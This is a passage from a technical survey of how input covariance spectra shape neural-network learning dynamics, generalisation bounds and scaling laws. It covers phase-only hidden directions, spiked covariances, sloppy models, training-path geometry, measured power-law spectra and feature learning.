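Some hidden directions are much harder to find than the one in phase retrieval. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) analyse one such case in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* and calculate how many examples are needed to find the direction.

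A Fourier transform splits a signal of N values into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). If shifting the signal leaves its statistics unchanged, as is roughly true of image patches, the waves are the principal directions of the data and their mean squared amplitudes give the covariance eigenvalues. The covariance then contains none of the information in the phases, such as the location of edges. An image that combines the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

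The student is a single neuron that must tell two classes of input apart. The first class is Gaussian. For the second, Ricci and colleagues take Gaussian inputs and alter the phase φ of one wave by adding a multiple of sin φ and a random number of quarter turns. This makes the second class non-Gaussian but leaves it with the same mean and covariance as the first, so the two differ only in higher-order statistics, starting with averages of products of four inputs. To separate them, the neuron has to align its weights with the altered wave.

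Let q be the overlap between the neuron's weights and that wave. In phase retrieval, the hidden direction changes the loss by an amount proportional to u². Here, with isotropic inputs, the change is of order q⁴. This power is called the information exponent, and a rough calculation shows why it matters:

1. A random start has an overlap q of about 1/√N.
2. The slope of q⁴ is proportional to q³, so an average step with learning rate η increases q by about ηq³. Noticeable growth takes about 1/(ηq²) = N/η steps.
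3. Each example also moves q at random by about η. Over N/η steps, these movements add up to about √(ηN).
4. To keep them below the starting overlap, η can be at most about 1/N². The number of steps, and so of examples, is then about N³.

With a signal of order q², the same calculation gives about N·log N examples. Ricci and colleagues prove the cubic result for isotropic inputs. One-pass SGD fails to find the hidden direction with far fewer than N³ examples, and reaches a fixed overlap with it given far more than N³·log²N. In simulations with N = 100, the neuron failed to align with on the order of N or N² examples, but succeeded with on the order of N³, or about a million.

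With unequal variances, the signal becomes λ²q⁴, where λ is the eigenvalue of the altered wave. If λ is about √N, the signal at a random start is N·(1/N²) = 1/N, the same size as q². The number of examples needed should then be nearly proportional to N. The spectrum does not help to tell the classes apart, since both have the same one, but it amplifies the altered wave, which does differ between them.

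The near-linear result is a conjecture because Ricci and colleagues calculated the average motion of the weights but not their random fluctuations. They also replaced the power law with a few eigenvalues that grow with N and set all the others to 1. In an actual power law with α = 2, N = 10,000 and an average eigenvalue of 1, only the first seven eigenvalues exceed √N.

The conjecture also concerns only the first stage of learning, in which the neuron aligns with all the high-variance waves. In a simulation with N = 300 and six large eigenvalues, the neuron reached this alignment after about 100,000 steps, but the loss began to fall only after about a million. The neuron then lost its overlap with the five irrelevant waves and converged on the altered one within N³ steps, or 27 million. With isotropic inputs, even partial alignment would have taken more steps than that. The simulation supports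 the speed-up, but one value of N cannot show that the number of examples grows linearly with N.

### Textures and photographs

Ricci and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training, its error was about the same on the swapped images as on the originals, so it was using the amplitudes. Later, its error on the swapped images grew relative to its error on the originals, which means it had begun to use the phases.

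They then trained networks on three versions of the data: the original images, images with every amplitude set to one, and images in which the lace had the amplitudes of the cotton. In the last two versions, only the phases distinguish the classes. The network started learning much later when every amplitude was one than when both classes had the cotton's amplitudes.

ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, behaved the same way on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. The images in all three versions of the ImageNet data had the same mean and standard deviation, so overall scale does not explain the difference. But flattening the amplitudes also strengthens fine detail in a photograph, including noise, which may account for part of the delay. The synthetic model rules out that explanation because only one wave differs between its classes.

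### Linear networks with one enlarged eigenvalue

A plateau can occur even when the target is linear. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) study a two-layer linear network with a linear teacher in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*. The network's output is linear in the inputs but contains products of first-layer and second-layer weights. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a network with very small starting weights learns slowly at first.

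The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + b. The teacher's weight vector β has length 1, and its alignment A is the cosine of the angle between β and the spike. Training then has two phases:

1. The weights grow along Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the direction in which inputs and labels are correlated, and it lies closer to the spike than β does. The growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to √(1 + ((1+b)² − 1)·A²), until the weights in that direction level off.
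2. The weights turn from Σβ towards β, at a speed set by the input variance in the direction they still have to learn.

In one simulation, with b = 20 and A = 0.3, the spike was 73 degrees from the target but only 9 degrees from Σβ. The early growth rate was 6.4 times the rate for isotropic inputs with variance 1. Fitting the labels along Σβ alone removes about 71% of the error, leaving the rest for the second phase. The simulated weights closely followed a pair of equations that Watanabe and colleagues derived for small starting weights and unlimited data. If the target is parallel or perpendicular to the spike, Σβ and β point the same way, so there is no second phase.

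For the test error, they consider a fixed set of n noise-free examples with fewer examples than directions. Small starting weights lead the network close to the smallest weight vector that fits every label, so its error is a special case of the formula for kernel regression without a ridge:

E = (1 − n/d) · [1 − A²·(1 − (1+b)/(1 + b·n/d)²)].

The next table gives the error for b = 20, with its share of the label variance in brackets.

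| Alignment A | Label variance | Error, n = d/3 | Error, n = d/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 (67%) | 0.90 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.56 (9.3%) | 1.20 (20%) |
| 1 | 21 | 0.24 (1.1%) | 2.10 (10%) |

Better alignment always reduces the error as a share of the label variance, the measure Watanabe and colleagues use for their conclusion, but it can increase the error itself. With n = d/10, the error more than doubles between A = 0 and A = 1, because a teacher aligned with the spike produces much larger labels. Simulations with 3,000 inputs closely matched the predicted shares.

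### A hidden direction in the low-variance tail

When the target is perpendicular to the spike, the formula no longer contains b, so the spike neither helps nor harms. A single strong direction can account for at most one example's worth of what the student learns, which is negligible when n is large. Under a power law with fixed total variance, however, the strong directions leave less variance for the tail, so a hidden direction there can be harder to find than with isotropic inputs.

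In phase retrieval, Braun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the teacher has a substantial weight in the first principal direction. If w* instead lay entirely along a weak direction k, their equations imply that, while the student is small, w_k would grow at a rate of 12λ_k and the irrelevant weight in direction 1 at 4λ_1. If λ_k is below a third of λ_1, the irrelevant weight usually becomes large first, and the student arrives near the saddle point at s = 1/3 with u still close to zero. From there, w_k grows at a rate of only 8λ_k.

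For α = 2 and 1,000 directions with a total variance of 1, this makes the escape slower than with isotropic inputs if the hidden direction is beyond about the 20th. If it is the 100th, w_k takes about 2,060 units of time to grow by a factor of e near the saddle, whereas u takes about 83 to grow by the same factor early on with isotropic inputs.

The Fourier problem has a similar threshold because its signal is proportional to λ². With α = 2, N = 10,000 and an average eigenvalue of 1, only the first 77 eigenvalues exceed 1. In direction 200, the signal is about 43 times weaker than with isotropic inputs. The conjecture of Ricci and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires the altered wave to be one of the high-variance waves. Ricci and colleagues contrast their speed-up with the finding of a 2023 paper by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, in which one-pass SGD failed on anisotropic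 inputs.

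## Deep classifiers on inputs with exponentially decaying variances

Deep networks usually have many more weights than training examples, so they could fit the training labels in countless ways. Most of these fits would predict poorly on new inputs, yet trained networks predict well. Chaudhari (2025) argues in *An Information Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning* that this is mainly because natural data fill only a few dimensions, and that deep networks can overfit when the data do not. Chaudhari's group has studied this with real images and with Gaussian inputs whose variances decay exponentially, labelled by a random network.

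### Sloppy models and sloppy data

The word "sloppy" comes from systems biology. Models of protein and gene networks contain many unknown rate constants, and researchers found that they could change these constants by orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit to experimental data.

Two matrices describe this behaviour. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space. If the curvature is h, moving the weights a distance s from a minimum along that direction raises the loss by ½·h·s². The Fisher information matrix measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weights move. In a sloppy model, each eigenvalue of these matrices is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the data constrain the weights strongly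 in a few directions and only weakly in the others.

For a linear student with squared loss, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so an exponential input spectrum makes the student sloppy. Yang and colleagues proved two weaker results for deep networks. The first bounds the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian or the Fisher matrix, but not how they decay. The bound is the mean squared length of the inputs (their total variance if they have zero mean) times a factor that depends on the size of the weights. The second result constrains the decay within each layer, because it shows that the eigenvalues of the layer's block of the Fisher matrix are at most a constant times those of the correlation matrix of the signals entering that layer. For the first layer, those signals are the inputs. For later layers, the bound implies sloppiness only if the internal signals are sloppy too.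 In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of the inputs, the internal signals, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix all fell over many orders of magnitude.

A model can be sloppy for reasons other than sloppy inputs. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, give an example with a single input variable, whose covariance has only one eigenvalue. A smooth function of that variable is close to a polynomial whose higher powers matter less and less, which is enough to make the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fall geometrically. They also point out that a kernel's matrix of similarities between training examples can be sloppy when the inputs are not.

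### A bound on the test error

Yang and colleagues used the loose directions to derive a guarantee. Their starting point is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. A second distribution P, the prior, has to be chosen without looking at the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

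test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q, P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) measures how much Q differs from P. In a direction where the loss is almost flat, Q can be as wide as P, so that direction adds almost nothing to the divergence. Most of the divergence comes from directions in which the curvature forces Q to be narrow. Yang and colleagues define the effective dimension of a network as the number of Hessian eigenvalues of at least ε/(2(n − 1)), where ε is the inverse variance of the prior. This threshold falls as 1/n, like the effective ridge κ in kernel regression with a fixed ridge.

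They calculated that a fully connected MNIST network with layers of 600 hidden units has an effective dimension of 2,429, about 0.3% of its 800,000 weights. Classical bounds add roughly √(V/n) to the training error, where V is proportional to the number of weights. With V = 800,000 and MNIST's 60,000 training images, this term is 3.7, so the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With V = 2,429, the term would be 0.2.

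The PAC-Bayes bound for the network is 0.32, which guarantees that the randomised network misclassifies at most 32% of new digits. The bound is loose, since networks of this kind typically misclassify only a few per cent. But it is well below 1, and in 2022 Yang and colleagues described it as the only informative analytical bound for deep networks. A talk abstract on the same work qualifies this by adding that the bound does not rely on compressing the network. Yang and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by numerical optimisation, using priors based on the observation that training mostly moves the weights in the directions that are not sloppy.

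*The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025) presents the bound as supporting evidence for the hypothesis that sloppy inputs help deep networks generalise. For a linear student, the effective dimension depends only on the inputs. With 5,000 examples and ε = 1, it is 24 when the 200 eigenvalues are λ_k = 25·e^(-0.5k), and 200 when the inputs are nearly isotropic and of ordinary size.

The labels affect the bound through the divergence, which also grows with the squared distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior. To learn a target with power p_k in direction k, a linear student needs a weight of about √(p_k/λ_k), which is very large if the target depends on a direction with very small variance. The bound is therefore small only if the spectrum is steep and the target also lies mainly in the high-variance directions. A result for one MNIST network cannot separate the effects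 of these two conditions.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained networks on inputs without a sloppy spectrum. They report that these networks generalise poorly and have neither a sloppy Hessian nor a sloppy Fisher matrix. Judging whether the spectrum is responsible requires knowing how the labels change with it.

### Training paths on synthetic inputs

The group's best-documented synthetic experiment is in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, which studies the paths that networks take during training and credits the input design partly to Yang and colleagues. The experiment was meant to explain a surprising result on real images. The researchers had trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 different ways and saved 151,407 snapshots. They represented each snapshot as a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, using the class probabilities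 it gave to all 50,000 training images. Even networks with different architectures and optimisers followed similar paths, and these paths occupied very few of the dimensions.

For each pair of snapshots, the researchers calculated the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero if the two networks give identical probabilities and grows as their predictions overlap less. They then used a method related to principal component analysis to place the snapshots in a space that reproduces all these distances. The explained stress is the share of the distance structure that the first few coordinates preserve. For CIFAR-10, the first three coordinates preserved 76% and the first fifty preserved 98%.

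For the synthetic version, they drew 5,000 training and 1,000 test inputs with 200 components and variances λ_k = 50c·e^(-ck). The teacher was a random network with one hidden layer of 50 units and five outputs, and the largest output determined the class. They trained students in 160 configurations, combining:

- one or two hidden layers of 512 units
- SGD with or without Nesterov momentum
- batches of 200 or 500 examples
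- weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0 or 10^(-5)
- ten random initialisations

All the students used the cross-entropy loss and batch normalisation. The main comparison was between c = 0.001, which makes the inputs almost isotropic, and c = 0.5.

The training paths were low-dimensional for both spectra. Ten coordinates preserved 87% of the distance structure according to the main text, and 99% according to the appendix. The percentage was slightly lower for steeper spectra. The researchers suggest that steep spectra make optimisation harder, so details such as the learning rate matter more and the paths spread out. Much of the extra spread near the end of training came from students trained with Nesterov momentum, which probably overshoots when the curvature differs greatly between directions.

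They also conclude that the choice of architecture and optimiser matters less with steep spectra, because the paths of different configurations were less clearly separated. Neither this conclusion nor the first explanation is about test error, and the two are hard to reconcile unless the details matter only late in training.

Networks normally start near "ignorance", where they give every class the same probability. In a second experiment, the researchers drew much larger initial weights, so the students began with confident and mostly wrong predictions. They chose ten such starting regions and trained 200 one-hidden-layer students from each. With c = 0.5, paths from different regions soon merged and spread out again only near the end. With nearly isotropic inputs, the paths stayed further apart. Ten coordinates still preserved about 85% of the distance structure for both spectra.

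Training paths can therefore be low-dimensional without a steep input spectrum. The researchers name the spectrum of typical data and the common starting point near ignorance as likely causes, and the starting point seems to be enough in this experiment.

### Why the paths of a linear student fill few dimensions

Mao and colleagues later analysed the same question for linear regression. They justify the simpler model by showing that linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 follow paths similar to those of deep networks, although the linear networks fit the labels less well.

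Mao and colleagues study a student that has more input components than its n training examples and trains by gradient descent on all the examples at once. At each step, its n training errors form a vector. K, the matrix of dot products between training inputs divided by n, has eigenvalues λ_k = e^(-c(k−1)). One step with learning rate η multiplies the error vector's component along the k-th eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλ_k. Mao and colleagues collect the error vectors of many randomly initialised students over T steps and ask how many principal components describe them.

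With many students, the covariance matrix of the cloud is a part due to the labels plus a part due to the initial weights, minus a rank-one correction.

The part due to the labels is the same for every student. If all the λ_k were equal, each component of the error would shrink by the same factor, and a student starting at zero would follow a straight line to the solution. Unequal eigenvalues bend the path because the student finishes the fast directions first. Mao and colleagues prove that the principal components of this part shrink at least roughly as

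e^(-iπ²/(nc))

for component number 1 + 2i, however long training lasts. The bound weakens as c increases, so a steeper spectrum can make this part higher-dimensional. In their calculations, the components typically shrank about twice as fast as the bound requires.

The part due to the initial weights behaves differently. Its k-th eigenvalue is proportional to

σ_w² · [1 − (1 − ηλ_k)^(2T)] / [η·(2 − ηλ_k)],

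where σ_w² is the variance of the initial weights. In a strong direction, the students' errors start far apart but converge quickly. In a weaker direction, they start closer together but take longer to converge. The two effects nearly cancel, so every direction with λ_k above 1/(2ηT) contributes about equally. There are roughly ln(2ηT)/c such directions, the same number that a linear student learns in T steps. With η = 0.5 and T = 1,000, this is about 14 for c = 0.5 and 69 for c = 0.1. Longer training adds dimensions to this part, and a steeper spectrum removes them.

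The balance between the two parts depends on σ_*/σ_w, the typical size of the teacher's weights divided by that of the student's initial weights. If the ratio is large, the labels dominate and the paths stay close together. Mao and colleagues counted the components needed to capture 95% of the variance. Once the ratio exceeded about nine, fewer than three components were enough over a continuous range of spectra and training times. When the ratio was small and the spectrum was flat, many components were needed however long training lasted.

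This agrees with the synthetic experiments on deep networks. Small initial weights, which correspond to starting near ignorance, give low-dimensional paths even with nearly isotropic inputs. With large initial weights, a steep spectrum brings the paths together because the students differ noticeably in only a few directions. Mini-batches add a term proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which spreads the paths out slightly more.

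The theory describes predictions on the training examples, so it does not show that students on low-dimensional paths generalise better. A student may even stay on such a path because it has not yet learned the weak directions.

### An easier task or a better-behaved learner

The teacher in the synthetic experiment is random, so a steeper input spectrum also changes the target, as it does in regression. The participation ratio, (Σλ_k)²/Σλ_k², also called the effective rank R_0, shows how much. For a long exponential spectrum, it is (1 + e^(-c))/(1 − e^(-c)), or about 4.1 at c = 0.5. At c = 0.001 and 200 directions, it is 199.

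Each of the teacher's 50 hidden units responds to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the participation ratio of these 50 sums can be calculated in the same way. The next table also includes a simpler two-class task, in which the label is the sign of one such sum and a student has the teacher's weights for only the ten strongest directions.

| | c = 0.001 | c = 0.5 |
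|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the inputs | 199 | 4.1 |
| Participation ratio of the teacher's 50 sums | about 40 | about 3.7 |
| Training examples per effective input direction | 25 | about 1,200 |
| Variance of one sum in the ten strongest directions | 5.5% | 99.3% |
| Two-class error using only those directions | 42% | 2.6% |

At c = 0.5, the teacher's output depends almost entirely on a handful of its 200 input components, even though it has 50 hidden units. At c = 0.001, the label depends on dozens of combinations of all 200 components.

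Kernel theory suggests how large the effect on test error could be. With 200 isotropic input components, there are 20,100 products of two components, so a kernel student with 5,000 examples can learn the linear part of the teacher but not most of the quadratic part. With four input components, all polynomials up to degree ten are combinations of only 1,001 terms. A deep network may do better than a kernel on either task, but worse generalisation on the isotropic inputs would not be surprising even if the network's Hessian had no effect.

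As in regression, the control is to scale the standard normal numbers z_k behind each input separately for the teacher and the student. Steep and flat scales for each give four combinations. If the test error depends mainly on the teacher's scales, the better generalisation is due to the easier task. If the error changes with the student's scales while the labels stay the same, the input spectrum itself affects generalisation.

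The results for simpler students suggest that the match between the input scales and the teacher's scales would matter most. When both are steep, the large inputs are also the relevant ones. With flat inputs and a steep teacher, the student would have to learn from the labels which few directions matter. With steep inputs and a flat teacher, it would concentrate on directions that carry little information about the label, and would probably generalise worse than with flat inputs.

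The last combination needs a c smaller than 0.5, because at 0.5 single-precision arithmetic would lose most of the contribution of input components beyond about the 65th. With c = 0.05, the participation ratio is 40 and the weakest component is still 0.7% the size of the strongest.

The published experiment covers only the two combinations in which the teacher and the student receive the same inputs. Mao and colleagues' linear theory also uses a teacher with no preferred direction. It is unclear whether anyone has trained deep classifiers on the other two combinations. Ricci and colleagues came close, using photographs whose classes differed only in phase, but their result concerns the start of learning, not how well a fully trained network generalises.

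*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* cites Bartlett and colleagues to support the view that models can fit their training data exactly without overfitting if the inputs are sloppy. When the labels are noisy, however, a linear student can do this only if the spectrum has a long, even tail of small variances, and overfitting is catastrophic if the spectrum is purely exponential. The experiment does not test this case because its synthetic labels contain no noise.

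The random teacher also differs from real classification tasks in how much information about the label lies in low-variance directions. Chaudhari reports that a network reached 65% test accuracy on ImageNet using only a band of image frequencies that held 0.06% of the variance. In the synthetic data at c = 0.5, the directions beyond the 15th hold about the same share. Because Gaussian components along different principal directions are independent, these low-variance directions carry no information about the high-variance ones. In the two-class task, a student using only these directions would be right just 50.7% of the time, even with the teacher's exact weights for them.

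## Real data and trained networks compared with the Gaussian testbed

The theory so far assumes that the covariance spectrum is known exactly. For real data, researchers have to estimate it, and the covariance leaves out much of the structure of an image or a sentence. Trained networks complicate the comparison further because their internal features change as they learn.

### Measured spectra

Researchers usually estimate α by ranking the eigenvalues of a dataset's covariance matrix, plotting them on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. If the dataset has barely more examples than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalues come out too small, so the end of the plot bends downwards even when the true spectrum is an exact power law.

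*Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* uses a stricter test, comparing the measured eigenvalue distribution with the one expected from a finite sample if the true spectrum were a power law. For synthetic power-law inputs, the two differ only by random scatter, so a systematic difference on real data indicates a departure from the power law.

The largest covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10's pixel values roughly follow a power law, but the smaller ones fall faster, more like an exponential. The dataset has 50,000 training images, about sixteen for each of the 3,072 pixel values in an image, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the faster decay. Some theorists model images with power-law spectra and others with exponential ones, perhaps because each family resembles a different part of this spectrum.

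The fit improves greatly after a random layer with 10,000 ReLU features, which gives α ≈ 1.22. The measured distribution of small eigenvalues still oscillates around the predicted one, with about one cycle per factor of ten. MNIST fits poorly with or without such a layer. Only about 711 of its 784 eigenvalues are nonzero, because some pixels hardly ever vary.

For text, the same analysis split Wikipedia articles into tokens (words or parts of words), represented each token by a vector and applied a ReLU. The resulting spectrum fitted α ≈ 1. If the vectors were random, this exponent mainly reflects how often each token occurs, since the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). It would then contain little information about how words combine.

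Power laws also appear in the brain. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* recounts that Stringer and colleagues found in 2019 that the eigenvalues of neural activity in the visual cortex of mice decay roughly as 1/k. The decay remained a power law when the mice saw images whose variances had been equalised, so the cortex does not simply inherit the spectrum of its inputs. In 2025, Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the recordings and found that a broken power law, whose exponent changes partway along the spectrum, fit better.

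The table also includes CIFAR-5M, a set of more than five million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. Worschech and Rosenow estimate α ≈ 1.3 for CIFAR-5M.

| Data | Description of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel values | Short power law, then a nearly exponential decline |
| CIFAR-10, random ReLU features | Power law, α ≈ 1.22, with oscillations |
| CIFAR-5M | Power law, α ≈ 1.3 |
| MNIST | Poor fit to a power law |
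| Wikipedia tokens, ReLU features | Power law, α ≈ 1, with oscillations |
| Mouse visual cortex | α ≈ 1, or a broken power law |

Small differences between these exponents matter because they are all close to 1. For a random teacher and one-pass SGD, halving the error takes about 20 times as many steps at α = 1.3 and about 47 times as many at α = 1.22. At α = 1 the learning curve is not a power law, and each tenfold increase in training time reduces the error by only a fixed amount.

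### Predictions from the covariance alone

Worschech and Rosenow tested the formula for a linear student on CIFAR-5M. They trained students with 1,024 inputs and different numbers of trainable directions at a learning rate of 0.05, and averaged the results over 50 random draws of the initial weights and the teacher. They compared the learning curves with predictions based on the measured eigenvalues.

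The formula should work here even though the images are not Gaussian. It is derived from the average step, which depends only on products of two input components and so on the covariance. Products of four components affect the scatter of single-example steps, but a small learning rate suppresses that scatter. The labels came from a random linear teacher, so the experiment combines a realistic spectrum with an artificial target.

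Loureiro and colleagues also used real labels. Their theory for ridge regression uses the covariance of the student's features, the mean squared label, and the average product of the label with each feature. They calculated all three from the complete dataset of 70,000 images, then predicted the error after training on part of it. They also proved that the prediction is the same for every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels, so they did not have to choose one.

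The predictions closely matched the measured errors when the student classified MNIST digits as odd or even. The match held for raw pixels, random features and a fixed set of wave-like filters, and it included the peak in error where the student can only just fit every label. The predictions also held for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with features taken from a trained network.

Discrepancies between the theory and the real data appeared when the training set approached the full 70,000 images. In the theory, a linear teacher produces every label, so a student with enough examples can recover the teacher and make no errors. Real labels do not follow such a rule exactly, so the test error stays above zero.

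On Fashion-MNIST, the method predicted the student's squared error but not the share of images it misclassified. The method also failed for logistic regression, a standard classification method, when used to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. It did work for logistic regression on images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10, with labels from a second network. Both the images and the labels differed between these two tests, so the comparison does not show which caused the failure. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether a different teacher would have given better predictions for the photographs.

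### Gaussian equivalence and its limits

These tests rely on Gaussian equivalence, the conjecture that for many kinds of data, a student has the same training and test errors as it would on Gaussian inputs with the same covariances. The usual justification is the central limit theorem. A student's output depends on weighted sums of many features, and such sums are nearly Gaussian even if the features are not.

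Ridge regression also has the advantage that its error depends only on the covariance matrices of the training sample and the full population, which are related in nearly the same way for a wide range of distributions. Classification depends more on the shape of the distribution. In the failed CIFAR-10 experiment, the student's outputs differed from a Gaussian mainly in the tails.

Bae and Jeong (2024), in *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, tested the conjecture during training. They used the hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues but drew its short random vector from mixtures of 2 or 16 Gaussians with separate centres instead of a single Gaussian. The further apart the centres were, the more training departed from the Gaussian prediction. Training followed the prediction again when they rescaled each component of the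 short vector to mean 0 and variance 1, so the departure came mainly from the changed means and variances.

Gaussian equivalence, like Yoshida and Okada's result for two-layer networks, is less reliable when a few features dominate the sums. It can also fail if training aligns the student's weights with a non-Gaussian direction. The task that Ricci and colleagues studied is an extreme case, because Gaussian versions of its two classes would be identical, so no student could tell them apart.

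### Spectral bias on image datasets

The eigenvalues of a nonlinear kernel are hard to calculate for real images. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, calculate them for an idealised set of inputs instead, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, and prove a bound that carries over to real inputs. To learn a fraction 1 − ε of eigenfunction k, a student with ridge ρ needs at least about

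n = (1 − ε)·ρ/λ_k

examples, times a correction for the typical sizes of the eigenfunction and the target on the real data. Here λ_k is the eigenvalue for the idealised inputs, and the idealised inputs also provide the measure of how much the student has learned. The bound predicts when learning can begin, and says nothing useful about its final stages.

The test of the bound used images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, reduced to 18 principal components, which kept about 80% of the variance, and scaled to length 1. The kernel corresponded to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. On all three datasets, the student learned a random linear target before a quadratic one, and the quadratic target before one of degree four. In most cases, learning began near the predicted number of examples.

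The predictions also worked after Lavie and Ringel gave all 18 components equal variance. This form of spectral bias therefore comes mainly from the kernel, which favours simple functions, rather than from unequal input variances. The targets were again artificial, so the predictions were tested on real inputs but not on real labels.

Lavie and Ringel also applied the bound to transformers, the networks behind most language models. In the kernel approximation, the number of examples needed to learn to copy the previous token grows at least in proportion to the window length times the vocabulary size. For a window of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 65,536, that product is about half a billion. They compare this with a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that an ability that builds on copying appears after about a billion tokens. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the bound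 counts whole sequences rather than tokens and also depends on the ridge.

### Different causes of the same learning curve

A power-law learning curve need not come from a power-law input spectrum. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), the inputs are isotropic and the power law lies in the teacher. The label is a sum of nonlinear functions, each of a different hidden direction, and the target power of direction k is proportional to k^(-τ). The power law then arises as follows:

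1. The student looks for the hidden directions in a d-by-d matrix of averages computed from n examples. Direction k adds a signal proportional to k^(-τ/2), while sampling noise is of order √(d/n).
2. The signal stands out once n exceeds about k^τ·d, so the student can find roughly (n/d)^(1/τ) directions.
3. The target power in the remaining directions is proportional to (n/d)^(-(τ−1)/τ).

Each new direction causes a sudden drop in error, and many such drops form a power law. A simple method that Defilippis and colleagues relate to gradient descent with a small learning rate reaches the exponent of this power law, and they prove that no method can do better. The proof applies to even functions that have a quadratic component, and it assumes that the number of hidden directions stays fixed as d grows.

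The student also affects whether a power law appears on isotropic inputs. Suppose a linear teacher's squared weights decay as k^(-τ). This decay does not help a linear student that fits noise-free examples exactly, because with isotropic inputs the student recovers the same fraction of every weight. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, study a student that multiplies two trainable weights for each input coordinate. With a penalty on large weights, training sets the weakest products to zero and keeps the strongest. If the penalty is well chosen, this student's error falls as n^(-(τ−1)/τ), up to logarithmic factors, even with noisy labels and far fewer examples than input coordinates.

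*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) describes another mechanism, sparse data, in which inputs are usually zero, like the count of a rare word in a document. Suppose input k is nonzero in a fraction k^(-f) of examples, with f above 1, and its nonzero values are scaled so that its overall variance is k^(-α). After n examples, most inputs beyond about the n^(1/f)-th have been zero every time, so the student cannot have learned their weights. For a random linear teacher, the variance of these inputs leaves an error proportional to n^(-(α−1)/f).

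With α = 3 and f = 2, for example, 10,000 examples cover only about the first 100 inputs, and the error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, it would fall as 1/n². If the number of random features N is the bottleneck instead, the error falls as 1/N² for both kinds of input. To minimise the error for a fixed compute budget N·n, n should therefore grow as N², whereas for Gaussian inputs it should grow in proportion to N.

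The next table lists four combinations in which the error falls as n^(-0.5).

| Inputs | Teacher | Student | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 2 | Random, linear | Linear, one-pass SGD | Directions that learn slowly |
| Gaussian, α = 1.5 | Random, linear | Linear, exact fit | More directions than examples |
| Isotropic Gaussian | Hidden directions, τ = 2 | Two-layer network, well-chosen penalty | Weak directions lost in noise |
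| Sparse, α = 1.75, f = 1.5 | Random, linear | Many random features, exact fit | Inputs that have never appeared |

A measured exponent is therefore not enough to identify its cause. Independent measurements of the eigenvalues and the target power are stronger evidence, especially if they are used to predict the exponent in advance, as Spigler and colleagues did for kernel regression on images.

### Scaling laws and capabilities

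Maloney and colleagues derived a scaling law from a student with random, frozen features. If a power-law covariance is enough to make the loss fall steadily, a falling loss does not by itself explain how large networks acquire useful abilities. The loss of a large network trained on Gaussian vectors with exactly the covariance of English text could follow a scaling law, but the network could not learn to answer a question or translate a paragraph, because the vectors would contain no sentences. This suggests that such abilities depend on structure that the covariance omits, such as the way words combine into phrases.

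Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, gives the covariance a larger role. Millidge argues that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data, and that any sufficiently expressive architecture will produce them on natural text or images, with the choice of architecture changing only the coefficients. On this view, nonlinear networks, like linear ones, learn the eigenvectors of the covariance in order of their eigenvalues, so larger models and longer training capture finer detail.

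In both positions, the power law comes from the covariance of the data. They differ on whether learning more of the spectrum means learning more about the process that generated the data or only explaining more of the data's variance.

The results above count against part of this shared premise. The data clearly constrain the learning curve, but their covariance alone does not determine it. Sparse and Gaussian inputs with the same covariance can have different exponents. The architecture can also change the exponent, not only the coefficients. On the same colour photographs, Bordelon and Pehlevan found a better exponent for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one.

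### Better exponents from learned features

Kernel theory describes networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the features barely change. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the random-feature model by also training the matrix that produces the features. With fixed features, the error after t steps falls as t^(-r), where r = (τ−1)/α as before. With learned features, the exponent becomes

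2r/(1 + r) if r is below 1,

and stays at r otherwise. Bordelon and colleagues call tasks with r below 1 hard. A random teacher always gives a hard task, because its r is (α−1)/α.

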